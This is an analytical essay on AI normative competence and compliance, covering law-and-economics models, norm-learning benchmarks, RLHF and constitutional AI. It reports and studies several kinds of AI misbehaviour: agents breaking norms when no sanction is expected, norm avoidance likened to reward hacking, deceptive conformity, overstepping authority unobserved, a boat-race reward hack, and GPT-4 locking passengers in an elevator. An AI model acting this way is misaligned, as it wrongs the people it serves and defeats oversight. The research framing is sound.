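# Whether AI systems can hold sound models of norms and take part in human legal and institutional decisions

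## Norms, adjudication and what a normative model is

A normative model is whatever a person or AI system uses to work out what people may do, what they must do, and what is fair or valuable. Human judges form theirs from statutes, earlier cases and an ordinary upbringing. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, get theirs partly from their training data and partly from instructions that developers wrote. A court, agency or firm that wants to use an LLM for decisions about people faces two easily confused questions: whether the system's judgments are good, and whether the institution may rely on them. The questions are separate because a very accurate system might still have no right to decide anybody's case.

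### An unpaid judgment

Suppose a large retailer has put an AI agent in charge of its suppliers. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions for someone, such as placing orders and sending payments. The retailer has told the agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and their record of keeping contracts. It has thousands of suppliers, so nobody checks every choice. One supplier has won a judgment against the retailer in a small-claims court for money due under earlier contracts, and the retailer hasn't paid. The supplier now has a new order to fill and wants the debt paid before it delivers. Should the agent pay the debt?

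The agent could treat this as a forecasting problem and predict whether a court would enforce the judgment if the supplier went back to it, how long that would take, and whether other suppliers would hear about it. An old strand of American legal thought holds that the law is a body of predictions about what courts will in fact do, and that view suits machine learning well.

The agent could instead apply the rule that a valid money judgment obliges the losing party to pay. This judgment is valid, nobody has appealed, and the retailer lost, so the retailer owes the money regardless of how likely enforcement is.

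An agent can apply a rule correctly without acting on it. A law student, for example, can apply the tax code of a country she will never visit without ever paying tax there. Accepting a norm means treating it as binding on one's own conduct, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called taking the internal point of view. It is doubtful that software can have such an attitude, but it can certainly show the matching behaviour by keeping to a norm even when breaking it would carry no penalty.

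Small changes to the case show how predicting, applying and accepting a rule differ. If the supplier is tiny and can't do without the retailer's custom, it will probably complain but deliver anyway. An agent guided only by an accurate forecast then has reason not to pay. Applied correctly, the rule still makes the money due, but only an agent that treats that judgment as binding pays. If instead the retailer can't do without the supplier, all three approaches lead to payment, and an observer who sees the agent pay learns almost nothing about which one produced the payment. The tiny supplier therefore needs the agent to have both normative competence and normative compliance. Normative competence is the ability to work out which norms a community enforces now and to predict how it will classify an action. Normative compliance means keeping to those norms even where a breach would go unpunished.

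Prediction and application can also diverge. A forecaster might predict rulings well from the judge's name, which no party could cite as a reason for a ruling. Someone who carefully applies a written rule will predict outcomes wrongly wherever people have stopped enforcing it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* gives an example: a red light means stop, but a newcomer who sees driver after driver go through it on an empty road at night may conclude that this is acceptable there. A norm, then, is a shared standard that marks behaviour as acceptable or not and that a group enforces. The group enforces it through sanctions, meaning any penalty for a breach, from a raised eyebrow to prison.

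### Why a group needs one source of rulings

Sanctions usually cost something to the person who imposes them. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, built a small economic model to find out when ordinary people will bear that cost with no police or state behind them. (Gillian Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar; Barry Weingast is a political scientist.)

The model has one seller and two buyers who trade repeatedly, with the buyers paying in advance. Sometimes the seller gets a chance to skimp on a delivery to one of them. Buyers can punish the seller only by staying away for a period, and it takes a boycott by both to deter skimping. Suppose, for illustration, that the good sells for $100 and costs $60 to supply properly, so that skimping on one delivery saves $60. A boycott by one buyer costs the seller the $40 profit on one sale, so skimping still pays. A boycott by both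 costs the seller $80, which is more than it saves by skimping.

So a buyer whose own delivery was fine has to join the boycott, though it may not know that anything went wrong. Each buyer judges deliveries by standards that nobody else can see. A firm that keeps no spare stock, for example, may find a two-day delay ruinous where another would hardly notice. Without knowing those standards, other buyers can't recognise a wrong to boycott over, and the seller can't avoid committing one. Letting the buyers announce their complaints doesn't help, because the seller still can't predict what they will complain about. An outside source of rulings does help if they all consult it and each knows that the others do. Hadfield and Weingast call this a classification institution, meaning a source that a group treats as settling which behaviour is punishable. It could be village custom as the elders state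 it, a merchants' guild or the United States Supreme Court. It needs no enforcement power of its own.

An unharmed buyer who joins a boycott gives up a purchase worth making, so it needs a reason to join. In the model, a buyer who fails to join reveals that the system no longer serves its interests. The others then stop expecting boycotts, and from then on the seller skimps whenever it can. How much the buyer loses as a result depends on how often the institution's rulings match its own view of what is wrong. Suppose, in the example, that the buyer values a good delivery at $150 and that one delivery in five is worthless when nothing deters the seller. The buyer then makes $20 a period on average, and would make $50 if all the bad deliveries stopped. Joining the boycott costs it $20 once, and gains it up to $30 in every later period. A reasonably patient buyer can therefore accept rulings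 that miss much of what it objects to, but not rulings that miss nearly all of it.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) derive the "legal attributes" an institution needs if buyers are to enforce its rulings by boycott. They consider a buyer who is deciding whether to join one. She has to know the ruling, so rulings must be public and clear enough that everyone interprets them the same way. Where rulings are ambiguous, someone must have the final say, as an official called the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland. Her boycott benefits her only in later periods, so the standards must be stable and govern future conduct. No institution can list in advance every circumstance a buyer may care about, so its materials must be general enough for her to reason from them to a new case and expect the eventual ruling to agree. The answer shouldn't depend on who does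 the reasoning or on what the person giving the ruling stands to gain, since either would make it harder to predict. If her case is truly novel, she needs a chance to present evidence and arguments.

The 2012 article proves that an order of this kind can exist among three actors under fairly tidy assumptions, but leaves open how one would start. The case for the attribute of impersonal reasoning rests more on interpretation than proof, because the model would also work if everyone could put each case to an oracle whose reasoning nobody could reproduce. Hadfield and Weingast set the oracle aside because queries would be expensive, people would have to disclose private facts, and a single respondent couldn't keep up with a large population. A cheap AI system might well remove the objections about expense and volume, but it would not address privacy or the suspicion that the oracle serves its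 owner.

More troublingly, the institution in the model needs support only from the people whose help is needed to punish wrongdoers. Hadfield and Weingast note that if two members of an elite can together deter the seller, the rulings can ignore wrongs done to a peasant without making the order less stable. Stability is therefore a poor guide to legitimacy, the standing that gives people bound by a decision reason to accept it. The model bears at most on perceived legitimacy, which is whether they do accept it.

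Legal philosophers had already arrived at a similar list. Lon Fuller asked what officials must do to govern people by rules at all. His eight principles, in the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's version, are generality, publicity, prospectivity, intelligibility, consistency, practicability, stability and congruence (officials apply the rules they announced). All but practicability, the principle that rules shouldn't demand the impossible, are also among Hadfield and Weingast's legal attributes. Their list also includes a neutral arbiter and an open hearing, which Fuller's lacks. Waldron thinks that any account of the rule of law needs such procedures: a hearing before an impartial tribunal, the right to present evidence and argue about the law, and a reasoned explanation of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* likewise separates formal principles, which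 concern the norms themselves, from procedural ones, which concern how institutions such as courts administer them.

The difference matters for software because a program could largely satisfy Fuller's requirements by applying published rules identically every time and never changing them without notice, yet still give nobody a hearing. Adjudication is deciding a dispute by applying norms to facts, with authority to bind the parties. The small-claims court did this when it heard the supplier and the retailer, but the retailer's agent does not, however well it predicts the court's decisions or applies the court's rules.

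### Where instructions run out

A more basic difficulty is that the agent's instructions contain nothing about court judgments. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that writing better instructions can't solve this in general, drawing on the economics of contracts. A complete contract would fix the reward for every action in every state of the world, and people routinely can't write one. They fail to foresee circumstances, or they foresee them and decide that the drafting isn't worth the trouble. Some facts can't be verified in court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it when more is known. Even an order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

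Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield claim that reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training, are incomplete for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to spin in circles around the targets without finishing the race. When Patel (2025) objected in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* that this was just a badly designed reward, Hadfield granted that a designer could fix the boat race but said that nobody can do this for everything, and that there is more to cover as a system becomes more general and autonomous.

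The paper's main example is a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. After training, a vase of water appears in its path. The robot ignores the vase because its reward doesn't penalize breaking it. A human worker on the same terms walks around it. Her contract has implied terms as well as express ones, and she knows that if she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it, she may lose future work, or she will feel ashamed. Adding a rule about vases wouldn't give the robot the same judgment, because whether breaking one is acceptable depends on the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase is acceptable, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. The worker fills the gaps in her contract by predicting what the people around her would condemn.

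Those outside norms also have gaps. Most traders would agree that a business should pay a court judgment, but they may not agree on how soon, or on whether the retailer may hold the money back while it considers an appeal or subtract what it lost through the supplier's late deliveries. At some point shared understanding runs out, and people turn to lawyers and courts. Hadfield makes a related complaint about constitutional AI, a method in which developers write down principles and train a model to follow them. In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), she points out that open-ended phrases such as "due process" only work in a real constitution because institutions settle who may argue, what counts as evidence and what happens when nine judges disagree. Some proposals would create bodies to give AI agents rulings of this kind directly.

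Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that outside norms are needed, and they wrote with robots and hand-built rewards in mind. A current LLM has learned many ordinary norms from text and would very likely avoid the vase without being told to, so that example is now less convincing. This weakens the point about gaps in the norms themselves much less. Training text records what people approved of at some earlier date, often in another community, and no amount of it can supply an answer to a question that the community hasn't yet settled.

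Their suggestion for getting a machine to act on such predictions is to have it attach a loss to any action it predicts the community will judge wrongful, in place of the guilt and shame that human workers feel. An agent with a loss attached to expected wrongfulness would pay the tiny supplier, while one with a loss attached only to expected punishment would not. However, punishment is easier to observe, and formal models of how a system might learn a community's norms start from it.

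### What to ask of an AI system that judges

An AI system that judges, or helps to judge, can fail in two largely independent ways. It may be wrong about the norms the community currently enforces, which includes failing to recognise that the community has left a question open. It may also be accurate about the norms but treat people in a way they couldn't accept as fair. In the Hadfield and Weingast model, for example, a system could predict the community's rulings perfectly and still reproduce the peasant's exclusion.

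Hadfield told Patel that even a system that provably made the world better off might be unacceptable if it couldn't offer justifications that enough of the population reasonably understood. She compared it to a court, which has to explain itself in ways the public will accept. This condition is sensible but weak, because a system could meet it with a fluent explanation that had no connection to how it reached its result. A losing party needs to be told the considerations that actually decided the case, in a form that the party can dispute.

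Delegation means handing a decision, or part of one, to someone or something other than the appointed decision-maker. The retailer can delegate its payments to software, but it can't delegate the power to decide whether the small-claims court was right, because it never had that power. Whether a court has the authority to delegate part of its own task depends on the law that set it up, and an AI system's high score on a test of legal reasoning doesn't change that law.

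Finally, someone has to be able to correct mistakes. Contestability is a party's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. If the agent refuses to pay, the supplier needs to be able to reach a person who can read the judgment and release the money, at a reasonable cost for a small claim. The retailer then has to correct whatever led the agent to refuse, or the next supplier with a judgment will meet the same refusal.

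## Learning rules from what a community punishes

Most of a community's rules are unwritten, so a newcomer has to work them out from what people do and how others react. Researchers who want AI agents to do the same have formalized the problem using game theory, which lets them define normative competence and normative compliance precisely. The experiments below measure rough versions of both.

### The formal model

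The setting is a Markov game, in which several agents act at each step and their combined actions determine the situation they face next. A classification scheme, C, labels each action in a given situation as permissible or impermissible. For example, a two-day delivery delay might be permissible during a strike and impermissible otherwise. A sanctioning scheme, σ, gives the probability of each way an agent might respond to a violation, such as a buyer's 70% chance of joining a boycott.

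C and σ form a sanctioning equilibrium when two conditions hold. First, the agents follow a joint policy, π*, under which they actually carry out the sanctions (a policy describes how an agent acts in every situation). Second, no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour while the others kept theirs the same. This condition applies to punishing as well as obeying. In the Hadfield and Weingast model, for example, a buyer who skipped the boycott would lose more from the boycott's collapse than they saved by skipping it.

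A newcomer doesn't know which equilibrium the community is in. We write θ for the unknown C, σ and π* together. The newcomer starts with a probability for each θ it considers possible and revises those probabilities as it sees who gets punished for what. Its reward under each θ is its material payoff minus the sanctions it can expect under that θ. Its beliefs are part of the state, so this is a Bayes-adaptive decision problem, and an action can be worth taking for what it reveals about θ.

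Suppose a discussion group tries to answer only messages that follow its house rule, but it ignores one proper message in ten and answers one improper message in ten. A newcomer thinks the rule is equally likely to be "use a smiley face" or "write in lowercase". The newcomer sends a message with a smiley and ordinary capitals, and somebody answers. The chance of an answer was 0.9 under the smiley rule and 0.1 under the lowercase rule. Each rule had a prior probability of 0.5, so the probability of the smiley rule is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If a second message of the same kind also gets an answer, that probability rises to about 0.99.

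A message with a smiley and no capitals would not have helped the newcomer tell the two rules apart. It would have had a 0.9 chance of an answer under either rule, so the newcomer's belief would have stayed at one half. A newcomer that copies everything the members do can join the conversation without learning which rule they enforce.

That may not matter if copying has no downside. But suppose an answer earns 1 point and writing in lowercase loses 0.2 points a message, perhaps because the newcomer's employer dislikes it. Over 20 messages, an agent that knew the rule could expect 18 points if the rule was the smiley and 14 if it was lowercase, or 16 on average. A newcomer that always uses both a smiley and lowercase can expect 14 under either rule. One that first tries a smiley with capitals, and switches to lowercase only if nobody answers, averages about 14.9.

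The shortfall from 16 is what the formal definition of competence measures. An agent is ε-normatively competent if, averaged over the communities it might enter, its payoff is within ε of what an agent who knew θ would get. A natural way to write this is

E[V*(θ) − V(θ)] ≤ ε

where V*(θ) is the informed agent's expected payoff, V(θ) is the newcomer's, and E takes the average over a distribution μ of possible communities. The newcomer that copies everything has a shortfall of 2, and the one that runs a single test has a shortfall of about 1.1. No learner can always get to zero. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it and suffer for it, then even the best learner pays for a breach.

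Nothing in this definition rewards keeping a rule that nobody enforces. An agent that correctly predicts it will get away with a breach, and commits it, is as competent as ever. Compliance therefore has its own measure, sanction regret, which is the excess number of sanctionable actions an agent takes compared with the equilibrium policy, with later ones counting for less. In symbols, it is roughly

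SR = E[Σ γᵗ (vₜ − vₜ*)]

where vₜ is 1 if the agent's action at step t is impermissible and 0 otherwise, vₜ* is the same count under π*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. What matters is the label and not whether anyone acted on it. A retailer's agent that leaves the tiny supplier's judgment unpaid may lose nothing in competence, but the unpaid debt adds to its sanction regret.

Both measures assume that C has a label for every action. Where a community hasn't decided whether an action is punishable, the newcomer has no fact to learn, and a regret score would depend on the label the evaluator picked. A group may also have several bodies that claim to settle what is punishable. *Normative Modules* (2024) treats this as a learning problem in which agents must identify the classification institution that the group treats as authoritative. The institution's rulings then coordinate punishment,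 because no agent gains by punishing differently while everyone else follows them.

Bayesian learning of norms works in simulations. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents rapidly acquired norms by observing experienced agents, and maintained them as the population changed. These agents learned from what others did, not from sanctions, which the paper leaves as a possible extension. A Bayesian learner also needs a set of candidate rules to start from, but a newcomer to a real community may never have thought of the rule it enforces.

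### Why groups keep pointless rules

Plenty of real rules have no more practical point than the smiley rule, which is a toy example. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these "silly rules". A rule is silly if following it leaves nobody else materially better or worse off, as with many dress codes, and important if following it directly benefits somebody else, as with speed limits. The label refers only to material effects, and silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

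One example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of the arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill along with the rest of the arrow. An AI system that learned to make arrows by watching them might reasonably skip smoking the feathers as wasted effort, and use whatever colour was available.

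It would then be breaking rules, and the best evidence for this is how the village treats the one man who makes his arrows differently. His are far longer than anyone else's and have bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. Without that reaction, an observer couldn't easily tell whether dark feathers were a rule or a habit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to explain why a group would go to this trouble. Its members repeatedly decide whether to stay in the group. In each interaction, one member is randomly chosen as an outsider's potential victim and another as the bystander. The outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is the type who punishes. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so, ignoring costs, the group is worth belonging to only if more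 than half its members are punishers. Members don't know the true share, so each estimates it by counting. A member whose prior is equivalent to having seen α punishers and β non-punishers estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as α / (α + β), and adds one to the relevant count after each interaction.

Interactions under silly rules carry no stakes for the victim, but they add to these counts. In the model, they are added to the important interactions without replacing any. If nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, a member sees on average ten bystanders for every important interaction, compared with one in a group without silly rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when members lose nothing by punishing, a member's loss from uncertainty about enforcement approaches zero as the share of silly rules approaches 100%.

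Punishing usually reduces the punisher's own payoff, and in simulations of 100-member groups, the size of this loss affected whether silly rules helped. Punishers lost a little in every interaction by signalling that they would act. When 95% of interactions are silly, there are 20 interactions in total for each important one, so a loss of 0.02 per interaction adds up to 0.4 for every important interaction, against a possible gain of 1. At that level, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly and groups with few survived. When the loss was much smaller, groups with many silly rules did better. They lost fewer members after a false alarm about enforcement, and they broke up sooner when enforcement really had fallen too low for membership to be worthwhile.

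Members of these simulated groups know all the rules from the start and learn only whether others will enforce them. In later work, agents also had to learn to punish. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) brought the idea into multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Köster and colleagues developed it in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), where agents foraged for berries, including one kind whose poison took effect only after a delay. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when others punished eating it, and better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because the second taboo gave them more practice at enforcement.

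A rule about feathers or smileys may give an AI newcomer one of the easier ways to find out whether a community still enforces its rules at all. To use it, the newcomer has to tell the rule from a habit, though neither has a visible purpose.

### A debate that shuts newcomers out

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can learn a group's rules from what it punishes. Two background agents, both running the small model GPT-5 nano, discuss hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They know a rule about what messages must look like, but a newcomer running an even smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, doesn't. The newcomer sees the others' answers and reasoning only if its latest message follows the rule; otherwise, each of them replies "No response." It goes through 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion on each, mostly observing at first and then taking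 part more and more.

All 48 rules are arbitrary so that a model can't succeed by remembering ordinary etiquette. Some require a visible feature, such as a smiley, a check mark or fewer than 30 words. Others require invented words, such as "gramblix" at the start of a message or "drendal" in place of "and".

The simplest newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy on the questions stalled below 30%. Using Claude Sonnet, a far stronger model, didn't fix the rule-following.

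Wynn and colleagues then added a separate step, called a normative module, that edits the newcomer's draft before it is sent and can use a stronger model for the edit. They tried four designs. Direct Edit gives the model transcripts of the background agents' conversation and tells it to make the draft consistent with them. Infer + Edit has the model describe the rule in a sentence or two and then edit the draft to fit. The Contrastive module looks for the difference between the background agents' messages and the newcomer's rejected ones. The most elaborate, Theory of Mind, has the model estimate what each background agent thinks the rule is and how strongly that agent is enforcing it, then combine these estimates with its own guess.

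The modules helped a good deal overall, but very unevenly. Direct Edit, which never states a rule at all, did best, with an average of 61% of messages following the rule. Infer + Edit managed 63% when Gemma 4 31B ran the module, 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, another small model. Inserting a symbol or fixed phrase was easiest, at 61% on average, while rules that required a word an exact number of times averaged 17%. With Qwen3 8B and Direct Edit, the newcomer opened with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the rule, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when the rule was that. (Figures for single rules need some caution. The paper's appendix gives the check-mark rule an average of 79% in one place and about 55% in another.)

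Some of these failures probably have little to do with norms. A model might work out that every message must contain "true" exactly twice and still be bad at writing such messages. The next experiment is more informative because it concerns what the models took the rule to be.

Here each background agent also had its own habits, which nobody enforced. The rule might be to include a lightning bolt, while individual agents also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The newcomers copied the habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the habits most. The two modules built to attend to sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied the habits somewhat less but still did so. In one run, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt but listed the other three as required too, and made up a purpose for each.

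These newcomers are copying pointless habits, like sending smileys in lowercase in the Bayesian example. This does them no harm while copying has no downside, and one could fairly call it prudent. Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them for rules, but they do it less when copying has a downside. Wynn and colleagues therefore added one by capping messages at 200 words, telling the newcomer and its module about the cap, and giving the background agents long-winded habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A selective learner would have left out the sonnet and kept the rule. Instead, both accuracy and rule-following dropped steeply for nearly all combinations of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used to run the modules, both fell by over 50% under every design.

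Wynn and colleagues take this as proof that the earlier success was indiscriminate imitation. This is the most likely explanation, because the newcomers that had copied most also declined the most. But the transcripts also contain sonnets and long checklists, which could make a small symbol harder to notice. Keeping the transcripts the same and changing only how burdensome copying is would separate the two effects.

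The accuracy figures are limited evidence about stronger agents because the newcomer is a small model. Gemma 3 4B has a lot to gain from hearing the others, which gives it a reason to learn the rule. A frontier model could answer many of the questions without help from GPT-5 nano and would lose much less by being shut out. The newcomer also has to write the drafts and use what it hears, so some of its errors are those of a weak model. The results also come from a single task, in which every rule concerns the surface of a text message and every breach draws the same immediate refusal. In an office, whether a remark is acceptable depends on who makes it to whom, and people may show disapproval by not inviting someone.

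### Whether competence needs special machinery

Wynn and colleagues conclude from the memory-only newcomer's failure that LLMs need some explicit normative architecture to acquire norms. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the newcomers were given different information as well as different architectures. The memory-only newcomer's instructions encouraged it to debate, and to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others wouldn't engage, but never mentioned a hidden rule. The instructions for three of the four modules did mention one. Of those three, the Contrastive module's prompt also suggested looking at required symbols and formatting, and the Theory of Mind prompt singled out small tokens and emoticons. The fourth module's prompt, Direct Edit, mentioned no rule but told the model to imitate. The study lacks an obvious control, which is a memory-only newcomer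 given one extra sentence saying that the group has an unstated rule and ignores people who break it.

The choice of model within the modules seems to matter at least as much as the design. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% across the designs, against about 35% for each of the two smaller models. Additions to the Theory of Mind module made almost no difference. In a trial on six rules with Qwen3 8B, the basic version followed the rule 20.0% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it also estimated what the others thought of the newcomer and 20.9% when it used confidence scores instead. Even Gemma 4 31B averaged only 28% on rules that required exact counts.

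A second benchmark comes closer to including the missing control. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer and five to nine other agents in a grid simulating a café, clothing store or similar space. The newcomer has errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and the community has one of 50 arbitrary norms. A norm might ban a marked zone, require a zigzag queue or reserve certain seats for people in certain shirts. Nothing physically prevents a violation, but a red X appears on the violator for everyone to see. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. Li and colleagues then fix its belief and test it on new errands, both in the same layout and in one it hasn't seen. In every test, an agent that ignored the norm and took the shortest route would break it.

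Li and colleagues tested current frontier LLMs, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None had a special normative module, but the researchers had each one write down its current belief about the norm at every step and gave it a running record of the violations it had seen. The best model finished its errands without a violation in 55.3% of tests. The share of tests without a violation could be higher, because tests with unfinished errands were not counted as successes even if the model violated no norms.

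So a general-purpose model instructed to look for a norm can often learn one, which counts against the strong claim about architecture, but 55.3% is hardly reassuring. Li and colleagues also identify a weakness that is worrying for any use in institutions. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from other agents' behaviour or from the sanctions those agents received. Training a model to predict which actions were permissible, for itself and for others, made it somewhat more competent, but it still learned little from others.

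People learn most of the law from what happens to others. A trader who hears that a competitor lost customers for ignoring a court judgment can learn the rule without breaking it. An agent that learns only from its own punishments has to wrong at least one person for each rule it learns, and it may never learn a rule if nobody it wrongs can punish it.

LLMs already know a great deal about social norms, and earlier benchmarks test this knowledge. Social Chemistry uses rules of thumb that people wrote for everyday situations, and Social IQa uses multiple-choice questions about familiar interactions. A model can do well on either by drawing on what it learned in training, so one that scores high may still score low on an unfamiliar norm. The newer experiments have a different limit. Li and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues chose rules that a model couldn't already know, which removed the knowledge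 that would help it most in an ordinary workplace, where many norms resemble those elsewhere. Their results probably understate how well an LLM would do there on a typical day. They are a better guide to cases where local practice differs from the general pattern and the model's prior knowledge would mislead it.

### Competence without compliance

In both experiments, every breach brings a sanction. Wynn and colleagues' background agents never answer a message that breaks the rule, and NormGym marks every violation. An agent that cares only about its payoff therefore has as much reason to keep the rule as one that treats it as binding, and neither benchmark can distinguish them. An easy fix would be to switch off the sanctions partway through, without announcing it, and count violations before and after. An agent that noticed the change and started to break the rule would show excellent normative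 competence.

Better norm learning could even make such an agent more of a problem, because an agent that learns which actions people punish also learns which violations they miss. Wynn and colleagues warn that models that pick up a group's conventions smoothly might also be better at deceptive conformity and manipulation in online groups.

An agent can also escape a norm without breaking it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Many norms have conditions or exceptions, and an agent may be able to create the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. For example, if the retailer's rule is to pay judgments once they are final, its agent might file a hopeless appeal to keep a judgment from becoming final. Sanction regret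 wouldn't capture this unless the community also classified hopeless appeals as wrongful. A person who had accepted the norm would see that the appeal defeated the norm's purpose.

Developers can run into the same gap between knowing a limit and keeping to it. Suppose a developer's internal tests show that a new model doesn't reliably stay within what it is authorised to do. The developer couldn't tell from a count of the breaches why they happened.

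A system can overstep its authority because it misjudged where its permission ended, or because it judged correctly and went ahead anyway. Clearer instructions and better norm learning would help only with the first problem. To find out which problem a system has, a developer could first ask it, outside any task, whether a given action is within its authority. The developer could then see whether it takes that action in a task where it has something to gain and no reason to expect anyone to notice.

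## Representing values in an AI system

A system that learns from sanctions learns what one community punishes. Developers of commercial LLMs mostly set a model's standards of acceptable behaviour before it is used in any particular community, by collecting people's ratings or writing down principles. Researchers have also proposed more structured models of value, models that reason about what the affected people could agree to, and models that take their content from the law.

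*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a content moderation case to illustrate what goes wrong with the usual ways of representing values. A platform uses an AI moderator to remove slurs. Some members of the minority that one slur targets have reclaimed the word and use it among themselves as a sign of belonging, and the moderator bans them for it. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

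### Preferences learned from ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, r, which gives each response a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often raters will choose one response over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Finally, they train the LLM to produce responses that score highly.

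Suppose 100 raters choose whether to remove or leave up a post in which a man uses the slur for himself and his friends. All five raters who belong to the minority would leave it up, but 76 of the other 95 would remove it. Removal wins 76% of the choices and scores about 1.15 higher than leaving the post up, so the trained moderator will tend to remove such posts.

The score doesn't include people's reasons. The 76 may have thought about reclaimed slurs and disapproved of them, or they may have mistaken the post for abuse. Edelman and colleagues object that preferences mix considered values with impulses, social pressure and passing fads, and leave out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings record their conflicting preferences but not the arguments either side might use to persuade the other.

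Some economists and philosophers have tried to correct people's preferences, for instance by counting only the choices they would make with full information. But then somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and they can't work that out from the preferences alone. In the moderator's case, people may disagree about whether a fully informed rater needs to know who is speaking.

Part of the failure comes from poor data, which the platform could fix by showing raters the whole conversation, recruiting more raters from the minority, and collecting separate ratings for hostile and reclaimed uses. A reward model could then learn to score the two uses differently. But someone would have to know that reclaimed uses existed before asking for ratings of them, and a banned user who appealed would still have only a score to dispute.

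### Written principles

Constitutional AI replaces many of the human raters with a written set of principles and a model that applies them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the original procedure. A model drafts responses to problematic requests, a copy of it criticises each draft in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the draft. Developers train a new model on the revisions. A model then picks which of two responses better fits a randomly chosen principle, and developers use these choices in place of human ratings. The principles therefore affect behaviour only through a model's interpretation of them.

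Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, from 2023, was a short list of principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others on Apple's terms of service. Several conflicted, and as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, the document gave little guidance on which should take priority. The 2026 constitution is meant to supply that guidance and no longer incorporates the borrowed legal texts. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for ChatGPT, ranks its rules through a "chain of command" and requires models to comply with applicable law. Both companies' documents have grown longer and more complex, but they still give only a few brief examples for a principle such as upholding fairness.

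A banned user can at least read documents like these, which is a real improvement over a score. But a rule like "remove racist language" doesn't settle by itself whether the post with the reclaimed slur should be removed. The post has to go if the rule covers any word on a list, but it can stay if the rule covers only language that demeans people for their race.

He and colleagues give a stranger example of the same difficulty. They had GPT-4 operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. A passenger told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. It later released them, reasoning that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good.

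### How far models disagree about the same rule

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the 2023 constitution and had five open models judge whether responses from real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, one about recognising a right to equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85%.

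The threshold is lower than it sounds, because one dissenter among the five models is enough to meet it. If each model independently departed from a shared answer 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of the conversations. For that to happen in 85% of conversations, each model would have to depart about 32% of the time, which is a lot of disagreement.

The wording of the rules probably accounts for some of it. One of Anthropic's original principles asked a model to choose whichever of two responses most supported freedom and equality, and a model can make that comparison even if neither response has much to do with them. He and his colleagues rewrote the principle to require that a response support them. Two careful readers who agree completely about equality could still disagree about whether a soup recipe meets that requirement.

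Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They had a model reword five rules to reduce disagreement among interpreters, measured by entropy, which is 0 if all interpreters give the same verdict and 1 if they split evenly between two. The interpreters were a single model told to read each rule in 12 different ways, most based on canons of construction, the maxims lawyers use to interpret statutes. In one case, a rule that a response "must discourage and oppose" torture and slavery was changed to say that it "must not promote or condone" them. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, perhaps because a response that has nothing to do with torture or slavery, such as a soup recipe, clearly satisfies the new version. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. A lawyer might well disagree, since a duty to oppose torture had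 become a duty not to support it.

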